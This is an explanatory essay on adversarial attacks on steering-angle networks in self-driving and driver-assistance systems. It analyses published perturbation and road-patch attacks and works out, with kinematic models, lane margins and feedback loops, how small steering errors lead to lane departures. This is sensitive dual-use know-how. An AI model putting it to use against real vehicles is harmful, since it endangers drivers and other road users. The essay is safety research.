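# Adversarial attacks on steering angles in autonomous driving, and why small steering errors can cause accidents

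## How a neural network steers a car, and what an attack on its steering changes

An adversarial attack on a steering angle deliberately alters the camera image that a self-driving or driver-assistance system uses to compute the angle, so that the system computes a different one. The change can be electronic, such as a faint pattern that malicious software adds to each video frame, or physical, such as a line of paint on the road. Earlier research dealt mostly with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, where a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the category. A steering angle, by contrast, is a number, and an attack may shift it only slightly. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) argued that a small shift can be enough to cause an accident if it comes in a sharp corner or at a critical moment. Whether they are right depends on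 the car, the road and the network, starting with what the network outputs and how that output reaches the wheels.

### From the camera image to the wheels

The simplest design is an end-to-end driving model, a single network that maps sensor input directly to driving commands or a path. Its forerunner is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 29 hidden units that took in a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse laser range image. Each of its 45 output units for steering stood for one curvature, from a sharp left turn through straight ahead to a sharp right. (Curvature is one divided by the radius of the path, in 1/m, so a sharper bend has a larger curvature.) The network was trained to output the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road 7 metres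 ahead. ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus, at half a metre per second. Pomerleau also saw that a network trained only on accurate driving has no examples of how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, a problem every later builder has had to deal with.

A quarter of a century later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA repeated the idea with far more data and computing power in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their network, DAVE-2, had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. It took one image from a front camera and returned 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, rather than a steering angle. This kept the output independent of a particular car's geometry. They chose 1/r over r because r goes to infinity on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero.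 The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, with each image paired with the driver's steering at that instant. To teach the network to recover from mistakes, the team added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, and labelled each with the steering that would return the car to the correct position in two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

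Bojarski and colleagues wrote that in such a network, one cannot cleanly separate the layers that find the road from the layers that steer. They saw training the whole network together as a strength. It also has a drawback for security, because the network produces no explicit estimate of the lane's position that another program could check.

Lane centering is a driving function that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane while a human supervises. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes it as continual steering. *J3048* (2024), from the engineering standards body SAE International, separates it from lane keeping assistance, which steers only temporarily, when the car is leaving its lane and the driver has neither signalled nor corrected. Researchers use the names less strictly. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a paper on testing driving networks, treats "lane-keeping" and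 "lane-centering" as synonyms, and considers a driverless version of the function in which a network such as DAVE-2 predicts a steering angle from a single image. The difference between the two functions matters to an attacker because lane centering steers all the time, so an error in its output can reach the wheels at any moment of the drive.

A lane-centering system can detect the painted lines and steer between them, but it doesn't have to. Comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, wrote in its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* that since 2021 it has shipped models trained end to end that make no reference to lane lines.

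In another widespread design, the network outputs waypoints, the points of a planned path, and a separate controller turns them into steering commands. Older versions of openpilot worked roughly like this. The model predicted the path a human would probably drive, and a model predictive controller, a type of optimiser, computed a trajectory the car could physically follow. According to comma.ai's notes on *openpilot 0.10*, that controller needed careful tuning to be just aggressive enough. The company had already stopped using it to steer on the road, while keeping it in training as a source of correct answers, and with 0.10 it moved to a new end-to-end architecture. NVIDIA has moved from predicting a single number towards predicting paths, and a driving model it now distributes to developers generates whole trajectories. An attack on such a design has to bend the planned path, and the controller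 then determines how much of the bend reaches the wheels.

### Degrees of what?

Most papers on steering attacks report a normalised steering output, a number from -1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The equivalent angle in degrees depends on the vehicle. The measurements Wu and colleagues report come from the Udacity simulator, where the maximum steering angle is 25°, according to Towards Data Science's *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity’s Driving Simulator*.

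Take a normalised steering output of 0.1 in that simulator. Multiplying by 25° gives a steering angle of 2.5°, the angle between the front wheels and the car's long axis. The angle of the steering wheel in the driver's hands is much larger. In most passenger cars it is 12 to 20 times the steering angle, and with a ratio of 15 it comes to 37.5°. To get the path, divide the tangent of the steering angle by the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. For a wheelbase of 2.7 metres the curvature is about 0.016 per metre, a circle with a radius of some 62 metres. (This is the geometry of a slowly moving car. At higher speeds the tyres slip and the result changes.)

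The same 0.1 can correspond to a different angle in another setup. In *Self-Supervised Steering Angle Prediction for Vehicle Control Using Visual Odometry* (2021), which uses the simulator CARLA, an output of 1 corresponds to 70°, so 0.1 is a steering angle of 7°. With the same wheelbase, that gives a turning radius of about 22 metres. Comparing normalised deviations across papers therefore requires knowing the scale each paper uses.

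The units are even less clear in recordings of real drives. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) follows an earlier paper in reading the values in Udacity's road dataset as running from -1 to 1, where 1 means 25°. But *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) reports values from -2.05 to 1.9, using the same factor of 25 and what appear to be the same recordings. At 25° per unit, the most extreme value would be a steering angle of 51°, which is more than the front wheels of an ordinary car can turn. The numbers may record the angle of the steering wheel in some other unit. Either way, angles in degrees taken from this dataset are somewhat doubtful.

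Production software has to distinguish these quantities. In openpilot, the *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* starts from a desired curvature, allows for speed and the sideways tilt of the road, and multiplies by the steering ratio to get the angle of the steering wheel. According to the description of comma.ai's dataset *commaSteeringControl* (2023), however, on most cars openpilot commands a torque, a turning force on the steering, rather than an angle, and the resulting sideways acceleration varies with the car, its speed and the road. So a given error in a network's output does not produce a fixed error at the wheels.

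### Perturbations, access and tests

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the network's input. If x is the camera image and η the perturbation, the network receives x + η. A bound, ε, usually limits the perturbation's size, which researchers measure in two main ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with ε = 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 8. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to every pixel.

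Chernikova and colleagues could make one of their networks predict any direction they chose with a perturbation whose L2 norm was 0.82. The images were in colour, 128 by 128 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 49,152 values in such an image, the perturbation would change each by about one brightness level out of 255. For their other network, modelled on NVIDIA's, the norm had to be 121, which would change each value by more than half of the full brightness range.

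Wu and colleagues describe their bound inconsistently. They set an L2 limit of 0.03, which they trace to 8/255, but their experiments run from ε = 0.1 to ε = 8, and for one attack they call ε an L∞ bound in one place and an L2 bound in another. ε probably counts brightness levels per pixel, in which case ε = 8 corresponds to the limit of 0.03.

How an attacker finds an effective perturbation depends on their access to the neural network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs and has to use trial and error. Wu and colleagues assumed white-box access, as did Chernikova and colleagues, who imagined an intruder controlling one of the car's electronic control units and forging camera messages on an internal network that does not verify the sender.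 Such an intruder could arguably forge the steering command itself. The advantage of making a faint change to the image instead is that a person watching the camera feed, or anomaly-detection software, may not notice it.

The kind of test matters at least as much. An open-loop test uses recorded images, and the network's output does not move the car. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated car and so changes the next image. The simulator of Bojarski and colleagues runs closed-loop tests using recorded images. It feeds a frame to the network, uses a mathematical model of the car to work out where the resulting steering takes it, warps the next recorded frame to match the view from that position, and repeats the cycle. If the simulated car strays more than one metre from the lane centre, the program counts an intervention and puts the car back.

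Open-loop results alone can't establish that an attack is dangerous. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, objected that most attack research had measured only prediction error on a static image or a fixed set of views, not whether a vehicle would leave its lane or hit something. Closed-loop tests, however, have no recorded human steering to use as the correct answer, as open-loop tests do, because no human ever drove the path that an attacked car takes. Wu and colleagues therefore used the network's own output for the unaltered image as their reference. They reasoned that a network too inaccurate to serve as a reference would be a threat even without an attacker. The steering error is then the difference between the steering angles with and without the attack.

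### An attack without a wrong label

An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the network gives the wrong label, for example by labeling a handwritten 3 as a 7. Predicting a steering angle is regression, the estimation of a continuous quantity, so the effect of an attack is measured by how far the predicted angle deviates.

Chernikova and colleagues attacked the same task in both forms. For classification they cut the steering scale into left, straight and right, with boundaries at 0.15 on either side of zero, or 3.75° on their conversion. For regression they kept the number and looked for a perturbation σ that minimises

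‖σ‖₂ − c · (F(x + σ) − y)²

where F is the network, y the true steering value and c a weight. The first term keeps the change to the image small, and the second rewards distance from the truth. In their example the predicted angle goes from -4.25° to -2.25°. As classification this is a success, because the label flips from left to straight. A shift of the same 2° from -10° to -8° would leave the label at left and count as nothing, although the steering error is identical. Regression registers both, but it doesn't supply a point at which the attack has worked.

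Wu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline. Almost any change to an image moves the output slightly, so they tested whether a perturbation moves it further than random changes of the same size do on average. Their image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for every camera frame. Both this attack and the noise add or subtract ε at each pixel, and they differ only in how the sign is chosen. The sign is random for the noise, while the attack uses whichever sign pushes the steering in the desired direction, left or right.

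Comparing an attack with random noise is a sensible control, but Chernikova and colleagues did not use it. They compared the squared error with and without the attack, and found a 69-fold increase in the worst case, which means the error itself was about 8 times as large. But beating random noise is a weak test of danger. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, noise with ε = 1 moved the output by only 0.002 on average, so an attack could move it five times as far and still shift the steering angle by only a quarter of a degree.

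### The two claims, and a remark that pulls the other way

Wu and colleagues introduce a universal perturbation, a single fixed perturbation applied to every frame, which is weaker than their image-specific attack. They write that "even small deviations may cause traffic accidents". For example, a small deviation in the steering angle may "result in a failure to steer around a sharp corner". They add that the weaker attack "could still be perilous if applied at critical time points".

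The two claims are not equivalent, although the paper joins them with "in other words". The corner claim is about how much steering error a bend of a given curvature leaves room for. The timing claim is broader, since a moment can also be critical on a straight road, for example when there is a lorry in the next lane. For the corner claim, Wu and colleagues point to a demonstration video in which the car becomes hard to control. They did not test timing separately, because a universal perturbation acts on every frame, including the harmless ones.

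According to the same paper, an attack on a regression model would typically count as unsuccessful if it only moved the steering angle from 1.00 to 0.99, because such a small deviation "may not have any noticeable effect on the driving outcome". In the Udacity simulator, that is a change from 25° to 24.75°.

Some small errors can be harmless and others dangerous, so there is no outright contradiction here. But much depends on what counts as small, and Wu and colleagues never give the size at which an error begins to matter, in a corner or anywhere else. The quarter of a degree that they dismiss is smaller than the average deviations they measured for the universal perturbation, which were roughly 1° to 3° at the front wheels. Whether a car can absorb an error of that size depends on its speed, how long the error lasts, and the lane margin, which is the distance from the side of the car to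 the lane line.

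## How a small steering error carries a car out of its lane, on a straight road and in a sharp corner

The rule already used to turn a steering angle into a path comes from the kinematic bicycle model. This model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slides sideways, so that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Under these assumptions the midpoint of the rear axle follows a circle. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026), a paper on the geometry of parking, gives its curvature as

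κ = tan(δ) / L

where δ is the steering angle and L the wheelbase. Speed does not appear in the formula, so in the model a car whose front wheels stay at one angle traces the same circle at walking pace as at 50 km/h.

A steering error changes δ and so adds a curvature error, Δκ, to the path that the car should have taken. On a straight road the consequences are easy to work out. In t seconds a car at speed v covers v·t metres, and with every metre its heading turns by a further Δκ radians. After t seconds it therefore points Δκ·v·t away from the direction of the lane. Its sideways speed is v times this heading error, and adding up the sideways speed over time gives the drift:

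y ≈ ½ · Δκ · v² · t²

The approximation is good while the heading error is small. The sideways distance grows with the square of the time, so a steering error that lasts twice as long carries the car four times as far. At 20 metres per second, a steering error of 1° moves the car 5 centimetres sideways in the first fifth of a second.

### A straight road at 72 km/h

For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres might be travelling at 20 metres per second in the middle of its lane, with a margin of 0.9 metres on either side. If nothing corrects the steering, an error of 1° carries the car out of its lane in about 0.8 seconds, and an error of 0.1° does so in about 2.6 seconds. The error of 0.25° that Wu and colleagues dismissed takes about 1.7 seconds. In practice, the next camera image would usually prompt a correction.

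In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) measured a 2011 Nissan Leaf, which has the same wheelbase as the car in this example, and found that its steering wheel turns 17.3 times as far as its front wheels. A driver would therefore notice an error of 1° at the front wheels, which corresponds to 17° at the steering wheel, but might not notice an error of 0.1°, which corresponds to less than 2°. They also had to allow for a constant offset of 2.7° in the steering-wheel reading before their models matched the car's behaviour on straight roads. That is about 0.16° at the front wheels, so the angle reading of an ordinary car can be off by more than the smallest error in this example.

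Solving the drift formula for time gives t = √(2m/Δκ) / v, where m is the lane margin, so doubling the speed halves the time the car takes to leave its lane. The distance it travels before leaving does not depend on speed, and with an error of 1° the car crosses the line after 16.7 metres.

Real tyres slip, which lengthens these times. In most cars the front tyres slip more than the rear ones in a turn, so the car turns less than the angle of its front wheels suggests. This is called understeer, and it increases with speed. For small angles and a steady turn, a simple tyre model replaces the wheelbase L with L + K·v², where K depends on the car's mass, its weight distribution and the stiffness of its tyres. The values Aertssen and colleagues measured on the Leaf give K as about 0.0063 s²/m. At 20 metres per second, the Leaf turns as if its wheelbase were 5.2 metres and takes about 1.4 times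 as long to reach the line. The table shows how long an uncorrected error takes to move the car 0.9 metres sideways, for tyres that do not slip and, in brackets, for the Leaf.

| Speed | 1° error | 0.25° error | 0.1° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.7 s (1.9 s) | 3.3 s (3.7 s) | 5.3 s (5.9 s) |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.8 s (1.2 s) | 1.7 s (2.3 s) | 2.6 s (3.7 s) |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.6 s (1.0 s) | 1.1 s (2.0 s) | 1.8 s (3.1 s) |

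The simple kinematic model, which ignores tyre slip, can be inaccurate even within its published limit. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) sets that limit at a sideways acceleration of half the friction coefficient times gravity, or about 4.9 m/s² on a dry road, and *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites the same limit. When Aertssen and colleagues drove the Leaf round a circle of about 23 metres radius at roughly 4 m/s², the model's five-second predictions were on average 1.2 metres inside the real path, more than the whole lane margin in this example. A model that included tyre slip was off by 0.3 metres. The times calculated without slip are therefore best read as lower bounds.

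A margin of 0.9 metres is fairly generous, however. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on a lane-centering system using patterned patches on the road, gives a Toyota RAV4 a margin of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. These figures are calculated from US lane widths and count the mirrors as part of the car. Since the time to leave the lane varies with the square root of the margin, the times on the local road are little more than half those in the table.

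### Time to lane crossing

A standard measure of these times in research on human driving is time to line crossing, or time to lane crossing, which Godthelp, Milgram and Blaauw (1984) developed as the time a vehicle needs to reach either edge of its lane. *The limits of path error-neglecting in straight lane driving* treats it as how long a driver can ignore an error. In that experiment, drivers let the car drift until the last moment at which they could still comfortably steer back. The faster the car moved sideways toward the line, the farther from the line they began to correct. The time left at that moment stayed about the same over a broad range of speeds, so the drivers were evidently responding to time rather than distance.

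The simplest way to calculate how long a car takes to reach the lane line is to divide its distance from the line by its sideways speed. *A Learning-Based Approach for Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2017) gives a formula of this kind for roads with little curvature, where the sideways speed is v·sin(ψ), v is the car's speed, and ψ is the angle between the car and the road.

This calculation is misleading for a sudden steering error. When the error begins, the car still points along the lane, so its sideways speed is zero and the formula returns infinity. Yet with an error of 1° at 20 metres per second, the car reaches the line in 0.8 seconds. After 0.4 seconds, the formula gives 0.67 seconds, when only 0.43 remain. *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing* found a similar weakness in normal driving, where the simple division gave poor results and a method that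 allows for the curved path fitted well. When a car did leave its lane, the simple division was more accurate, but only very shortly before the crossing. A warning based on the simple division may therefore come too late.

### A corner with a radius of 15 metres

Now let the same car turn a right-angled street corner with a radius of 15 metres. It needs a steering angle of 10.2° over a quarter circle 23.6 metres long. Suppose that the network's output is 20% too small throughout. The front wheels then stand at 8.2°, the radius of the path grows to 18.8 metres, and the car crosses the outer line after about 11.5 metres, roughly halfway round. (The drift formula treats the lane as if it were straight. Exact geometry gives 11.9 metres.)

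On a straight road, the same 2° steering error would take the car over the line after 11.7 metres, practically the same distance as in the corner. The distances are so close because curvature depends on the tangent of the steering angle, which rises only about 3% faster at 10° than at zero. Since cars take corners slowly, the car needs 1.9 seconds to reach the line in the corner, at 6 metres per second, compared with 0.6 seconds on the straight at 20 metres per second. Drift alone therefore can't explain why a small steering error should be especially dangerous in a sharp corner, and if anything it suggests that fast, straight roads are the greater concern.

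Wu and colleagues did not say how large a steering error must be to matter, but this can be estimated from the geometry of the corner. On a long enough straight, any constant, uncorrected error will take a car out of its lane, but in a corner it must do so before the corner ends. In this one, the error must be at least about 0.6° to use up 0.9 metres by the end of the quarter turn. With the local-road margin of 0.285 metres, 0.2° is enough. The average deviations that Wu and colleagues measured for their universal perturbation, roughly 1° to 3°, exceed both values. The quarter of a degree that they dismissed exceeds only the smaller one. If nothing corrects the error, their claim that a small deviation can make a car fail to get round a sharp corner is therefore right for an attack as strong as theirs, at least for a car of these dimensions.

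### What else could make a corner dangerous

The corner needs a large steering angle for several seconds. On a straight road the correct angle is close to zero, so a network does no harm if it returns zero for an image it can't interpret, or an angle that is too small by a fixed percentage. In the corner, returning zero is an error of 10.2°, and the car crosses the line after 5.3 metres.

Human errors seem to be proportional in this way. In the simulator experiment of *Speed choice and steering behavior in curve driving*, drivers' steering errors grew linearly with the steering-wheel angle that the curve required. The drivers slowed down just enough to keep the time to line crossing at the inner edge constant for every radius. This fits the hypothesis in *Satisficing curve negotiation* that drivers try to keep their time to line crossing above a minimum, and slow down when a curve would take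 them below it. If so, a car cornering at a normal speed has a safety margin suited to normal errors, and an attacker's error is added to those.

The car also has to start turning in the right place. If it drives straight on for 0.9 metres too long and then steers perfectly, its whole path shifts 0.9 metres in its original direction of travel. By the exit, the car has turned through 90°, so the shift is entirely sideways and the margin is gone. At 6 metres per second, the car covers those 0.9 metres in 0.15 seconds. *Vehicle control during curve driving* reports that human drivers steer in anticipation of the corner, based on the curvature they see and their sense of how the car responds. Unlike a straight road, a corner therefore has a moment when even a small steering error may be critical, if it delays the turn and the car doesn't make up for it further round.

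A car also has less room in a bend, because its rear wheels cut inside the front ones. By the formulas in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, the midpoint of the front axle in this corner follows a circle with a radius about 0.24 metres larger than that of the rear axle, so the car takes up about that much more of the lane. This is more than 40% of the 0.57 metres of total free width on the local road of Sato and colleagues.

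### Grip and steering limits

Limited tyre grip may explain why a steering error is harder to correct in a corner, but its effect depends heavily on speed. The tyre tests of Aertssen and colleagues give a friction coefficient close to 1.0, so the tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of up to about 9.8 m/s². A corner of 15 metres radius uses 2.4 m/s² of this at 6 metres per second, which leaves plenty for a correction. At 10 metres per second it uses 6.7 m/s², and only about 3 m/s² remain for tightening the turn. At just over 12 metres per second nothing remains. Braking also reduces the grip left for turning, a trade-off known as the friction ellipse. On a straight road, all the grip is available for steering back. Lack of grip can therefore make a steering error impossible to correct in a corner taken fast or on a slippery surface, but it explains little about a car that turns at 20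 km/h on dry asphalt.

With a maximum steering angle of 25°, as in the Udacity simulator, the tightest circle this car can drive has a radius of 5.8 metres, so a 15-metre corner needs much less than the full angle. The limit on how fast the steering angle can change is more restrictive. Sato and colleagues report a limit of 0.25° per hundredth of a second for the lane-centering system they attacked. They calculate that the largest change possible in one camera frame, 1.25°, moves the car by up to 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. That fits only if they mean the angle of the steering wheel, since the same change at the front wheels would move the car about 4 millimetres.

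On that reading, and with the Leaf's steering ratio, the front wheels can turn about 1.4° per second. Recovering the missing 2° would take 1.4 seconds. Reaching the full 10.2° would take seven seconds, but at 6 metres per second the car is through the corner in less than four. A lane-centering system with this limit could not take the corner even without an attack. The claim about corners therefore applies mainly to systems that turn at junctions by themselves.

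### What lies on the outside of a bend

The severity of an accident depends on what the car meets after it crosses the line. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car that drifts to the outside of a bend goes onto the roadside if the bend is left-hand and into the oncoming lane if it is right-hand. For the roadside, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Roadside Design Improvements at Curves* recommends wider shoulders, flatter slopes and a strip free of trees and poles on the outside of curves, so that a driver who has left the road can regain control. Where a steep drop or a fixed object has to stay, it suggests a barrier, which makes the crash less severe but leaves little room to recover.

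According to the same document, curves account for 27% of fatal crashes in the United States, and the vehicle leaves the roadway in 80% of these. The Federal Highway Administration's *Horizontal Curve Safety* puts the average crash rate in curves at about three times that of other stretches of road. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Characterizing Curve Crashes in Florida* (2023) gives the same factor of three and reports that close to 20% of US highway crashes in 2019 happened on curves. If the figures are comparable, crashes in curves are more likely to be fatal than the average crash, because curves account for a larger share of fatal crashes than of all crashes.

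These statistics support the view that leaving the lane in a curve is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about steering errors. They cover human drivers, who may be speeding, tired or drunk, and "curve" in road engineering includes the long bends of rural highways as well as sharp ones. Crash rates also don't measure the size of the steering error, so they can't show that it takes a smaller error to cause a crash in a curve than on a straight road.

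### Turns in the training data

The training data for driving networks contains far fewer bends than straights. In *FPD-Drive* (2026), 63% of the original training data for an end-to-end driving model was straight driving. To fill the gap, its developers generated 158,800 artificial scenes, all but 1,800 of them for left or right turns. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, collected a balanced set of left turns, right turns and straight drives. When he divided the recordings into the quarter-second windows used to train the network, 89% still showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the road before and after it. He also discarded windows that mixed steering directions, which removed some of the moments when a turn begins.

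Late in training, the network's squared error on held-out windows was about twice as large for right turns as for straight driving, and 2.6 times as large for left turns. Taking square roots, the error was about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large in turns. This difference is modest, and in Kieto's runs the network drove for hours without a collision, though there was no other traffic.

Larger models show a wider gap between straight roads and turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested turns in photorealistic simulators built from recordings of real drives. In one of these simulators, four current driving models completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of equally long turns. Crossing a lane marking did not by itself count as a failure. Failed turns often ended off the road, and in one simulator 95% of those cases involved contact with fixed surroundings.

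A shortage of turns in the training data seems to account for part of this. A lane-keeping model that had completed 19% of the turns in one simulator completed 51% after further training on driving logs. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the models mostly plan turns correctly when given views from the human driver's position. Inside junctions, one model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it was given the human driver's views, and in 12% when it drove by itself.

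Gao and colleagues then looked for the error that causes a turn to fail. They chose turns that a model normally completes and shifted or rotated the car at the entry to the junction. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. Rotating the car by 4° caused failures in 3 of 17 turns for one model, 5 of 27 for another and 14 of 44 for a third. Two of the models failed only when the car pointed too far towards the inside of the turn, and the third only when it pointed too far towards the outside, so an attacker would have to know which way to push the car.

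In the corner calculated above, a 2° steering error produces a 4° heading error in just over 5 metres, while the car is still well inside its lane. To test the effect of a brief error directly, Gao and colleagues also made the car follow a wrong plan for half a second inside the junction. The car ended up 3° to 6° off its heading but at most 10 centimetres off its path, and some turns failed as a result.

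## When steering errors are corrected and when they build up

The times calculated so far assume that nothing corrects the steering, but in normal driving the network does. When the car drifts to the right, the next camera image shows the lane from further right, and a well-trained network steers back to the left. Because of this loop, most small errors disappear unnoticed, and a steering error becomes dangerous only if the loop can't correct it quickly enough.

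### A simple model of the loop

On a straight road, the behaviour of a lane-keeping network can be approximated as

δ = −k·y − h·ψ + b

where y is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, ψ is its heading error, and b is a bias, a constant steering error from an attack or a fault. All of these, and the steering angle δ, count as positive to the right. The gain k is the number of degrees by which the network steers back per metre of offset, and h is the same for each degree of heading error.

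A steering bias moves the car sideways until the network's correction cancels the bias. The car then runs parallel to the lane (ψ = 0) with its front wheels straight (δ = 0), at a sideways offset of y = b/k.

With a gain of 1° per metre, a bias of 0.5° therefore costs half a metre, and a car with a lane margin of 0.9 metres stays in its lane. A bias of 1° would settle at one metre, so the car crosses the line first. How soon depends on h. If h is 0.43, the smallest value at which the car doesn't overshoot its new position, it takes 2.4 seconds at 20 metres per second, three times as long as with no correction. (This again ignores tyre slip.)

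With the quarter-degree steering error that Wu and colleagues dismissed, the car settles 0.25 metres off course, just within even the narrow margin of a local road. Their universal perturbation caused average deviations of 1° to 3°, and the car would settle 1 to 3 metres off course if these were always in the same direction.

All this depends on the gain, which an end-to-end driving model learns from its training data instead of having it set directly. Bojarski and colleagues trained their network to recover from an offset in two seconds. If the car returns along a single arc, that implies a gain of about 0.8° of steering per metre off centre at 10 metres per second, but only 0.2° per metre at 20. At the lower gain, a steering error of a quarter of a degree would carry the car more than a metre off centre. A network that learned such gentle corrections at high speed would therefore be much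 easier to push out of its lane than the 1° example suggests.

In the model, the steering angle returns to zero once the car has settled, even though the attack is still running. Comparing steering angles between an attacked drive and a normal one would then show almost no difference. The frame-by-frame comparison that Wu and colleagues used avoids this problem.

### A brief error

Suppose the steering is off by 1° for 0.2 seconds at 20 metres per second. The car has barely moved sideways when the error ends, but it now points about 1.5° away from the lane's direction. If the wheels then stayed straight, it would drift sideways at half a metre per second and reach the line roughly 1.6 seconds later.

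A network with the gains above can easily correct the car's path in that time. The car reaches 16 centimetres off centre about half a second after the error ends, then returns. Even if the network did nothing for a full second, the car would get no further than about 0.6 metres from centre. A 0.2-second error would have to be nearly 6° to push the car over the line.

A brief steering error is therefore usually harmless if nothing stops the control loop from correcting it. This counts against the claim that a weak attack at a critical moment is dangerous, at least on an open, straight road. For the attack to be dangerous, the car must have too little room or time to correct the error, or the correction itself must fail.

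### Why the correction can fail

The most obvious reason is that the attack continues. In the 15-metre-radius corner described earlier, a car whose steering falls short by a constant 2° crosses the outer line about halfway round if nothing corrects it. With the correcting loop, it still crosses the line, but only after about 21 of the corner's 23.6 metres. With a gain of 2° per metre, it would get round. So whether a small error makes a car miss a corner can depend on how strongly the network steers back, as well as on the size of the error.

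A stronger attack can break the feedback loop. The network gets information about the car's drift only from the camera image, which the attacker is altering. An image-specific attack can in principle hold the output at a chosen angle whatever the camera shows. This amounts to setting k and h to zero, so the car drifts without correction.

In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues connected openpilot to the driving simulator LGSVL and placed a patterned patch on the road, following the design of Sato and colleagues. The patch made the car drift more than a metre sideways, into the opposite lane, but the car returned to its own lane after passing the patch. The car left its lane when the attacker could alter 30% of the patch's pixels, but only wobbled within it when the limit was 10%.

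At that time, openpilot steered along a weighted average of the lane's centre, calculated from the detected lines, and a separately predicted path. The weights depended on the network's confidence in the lines. Liang and colleagues saw this confidence drop sharply as the car approached the patch, before the car had begun to deviate. The plan then followed the predicted path, which the patch had bent to the left. In terms of the model, the patch both weakened the feedback and added a bias.

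The correction also fails if the wheels can't turn any further. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres must turn its front wheels by 22.6° to follow a corner with a radius of 6.5 metres. If the wheels can turn by at most 25°, the car has only 2.4° left to correct a drift to the outside, however large the drift is. This limit matters only in very tight turns.

Gaps in the network's training data can also let errors build up. The gains k and h describe how the network steers near the lane centre, where the data contains many examples. At a position or heading absent from the data, the network may steer back too weakly, or even the wrong way. This may explain the turns that failed after a 4° rotation in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

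### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Networks that learn to steer from recordings of human driving use imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Ross and Bagnell analysed the central weakness of this method in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result and proposes a remedy.

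Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a network imitates the expert. If the network chooses a different action with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into, its total penalty is at most the expert's plus T²ε. The T is squared because the network has T opportunities to make a mistake, and any mistake may put it in unfamiliar situations, where it can keep making mistakes for up to T steps.

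For one minute of driving at 20 frames per second, T is 1,200. At a rate of one mistake per 100,000 frames, the bound on the extra cost is 14.4, equivalent to about 14 completely wrong steps. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

This is an upper bound, but Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show quadratic growth. They cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training the program always receives the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own last prediction. By Kääriäinen's formula, an error rate of one in a thousand can lead to 284 expected mistakes in a sequence of a thousand items. The program cannot detect its mistakes, whereas a driving network gets a new image in every frame.

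Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which the cost grows only in proportion to T. Suppose that a single wrong action, followed by perfect driving from the expert, never adds more than u to the cost. If the network's error rate is ε in the situations its own driving leads to, its extra cost is at most uTε. In the one-minute example, with u equal to 40 steps, or two seconds of bad driving, the bound is 0.48. The condition holds with a small u if an expert could get the car back to normal within a few steps of an error. A critical moment is one at which even perfect driving after the error would come too late to do this.

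Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which first trains a network on the expert's driving. It then lets the network drive, records the situations that arise, and asks the expert for the correct action in each. It adds these examples to the training data, trains a new network on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In the simplest form of their proof, they assume a strongly convex loss function, unlimited data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Under these conditions, one of the networks will have an extra cost that grows only linearly with the length of the drive. DAgger did better than earlier methods on Super Tux Kart, a car-racing game.

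Applying these results to steering angles requires some caution. They count an action as either right or wrong, but a steering network differs slightly from the human driver in almost every frame. Without a tolerance for these small differences, ε would be close to 1 and the quadratic bound would be useless, since the cost of a drive can't exceed T. The assumption of a strongly convex loss also fits deep networks poorly.

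Training a network to recover from steering errors, whether by DAgger or with the shifted images of Bojarski and colleagues, should help a car return to its lane after a brief attack. It offers much less protection during an attack, when the network is reacting to a falsified image.

### Does steering error on recorded images predict driving?

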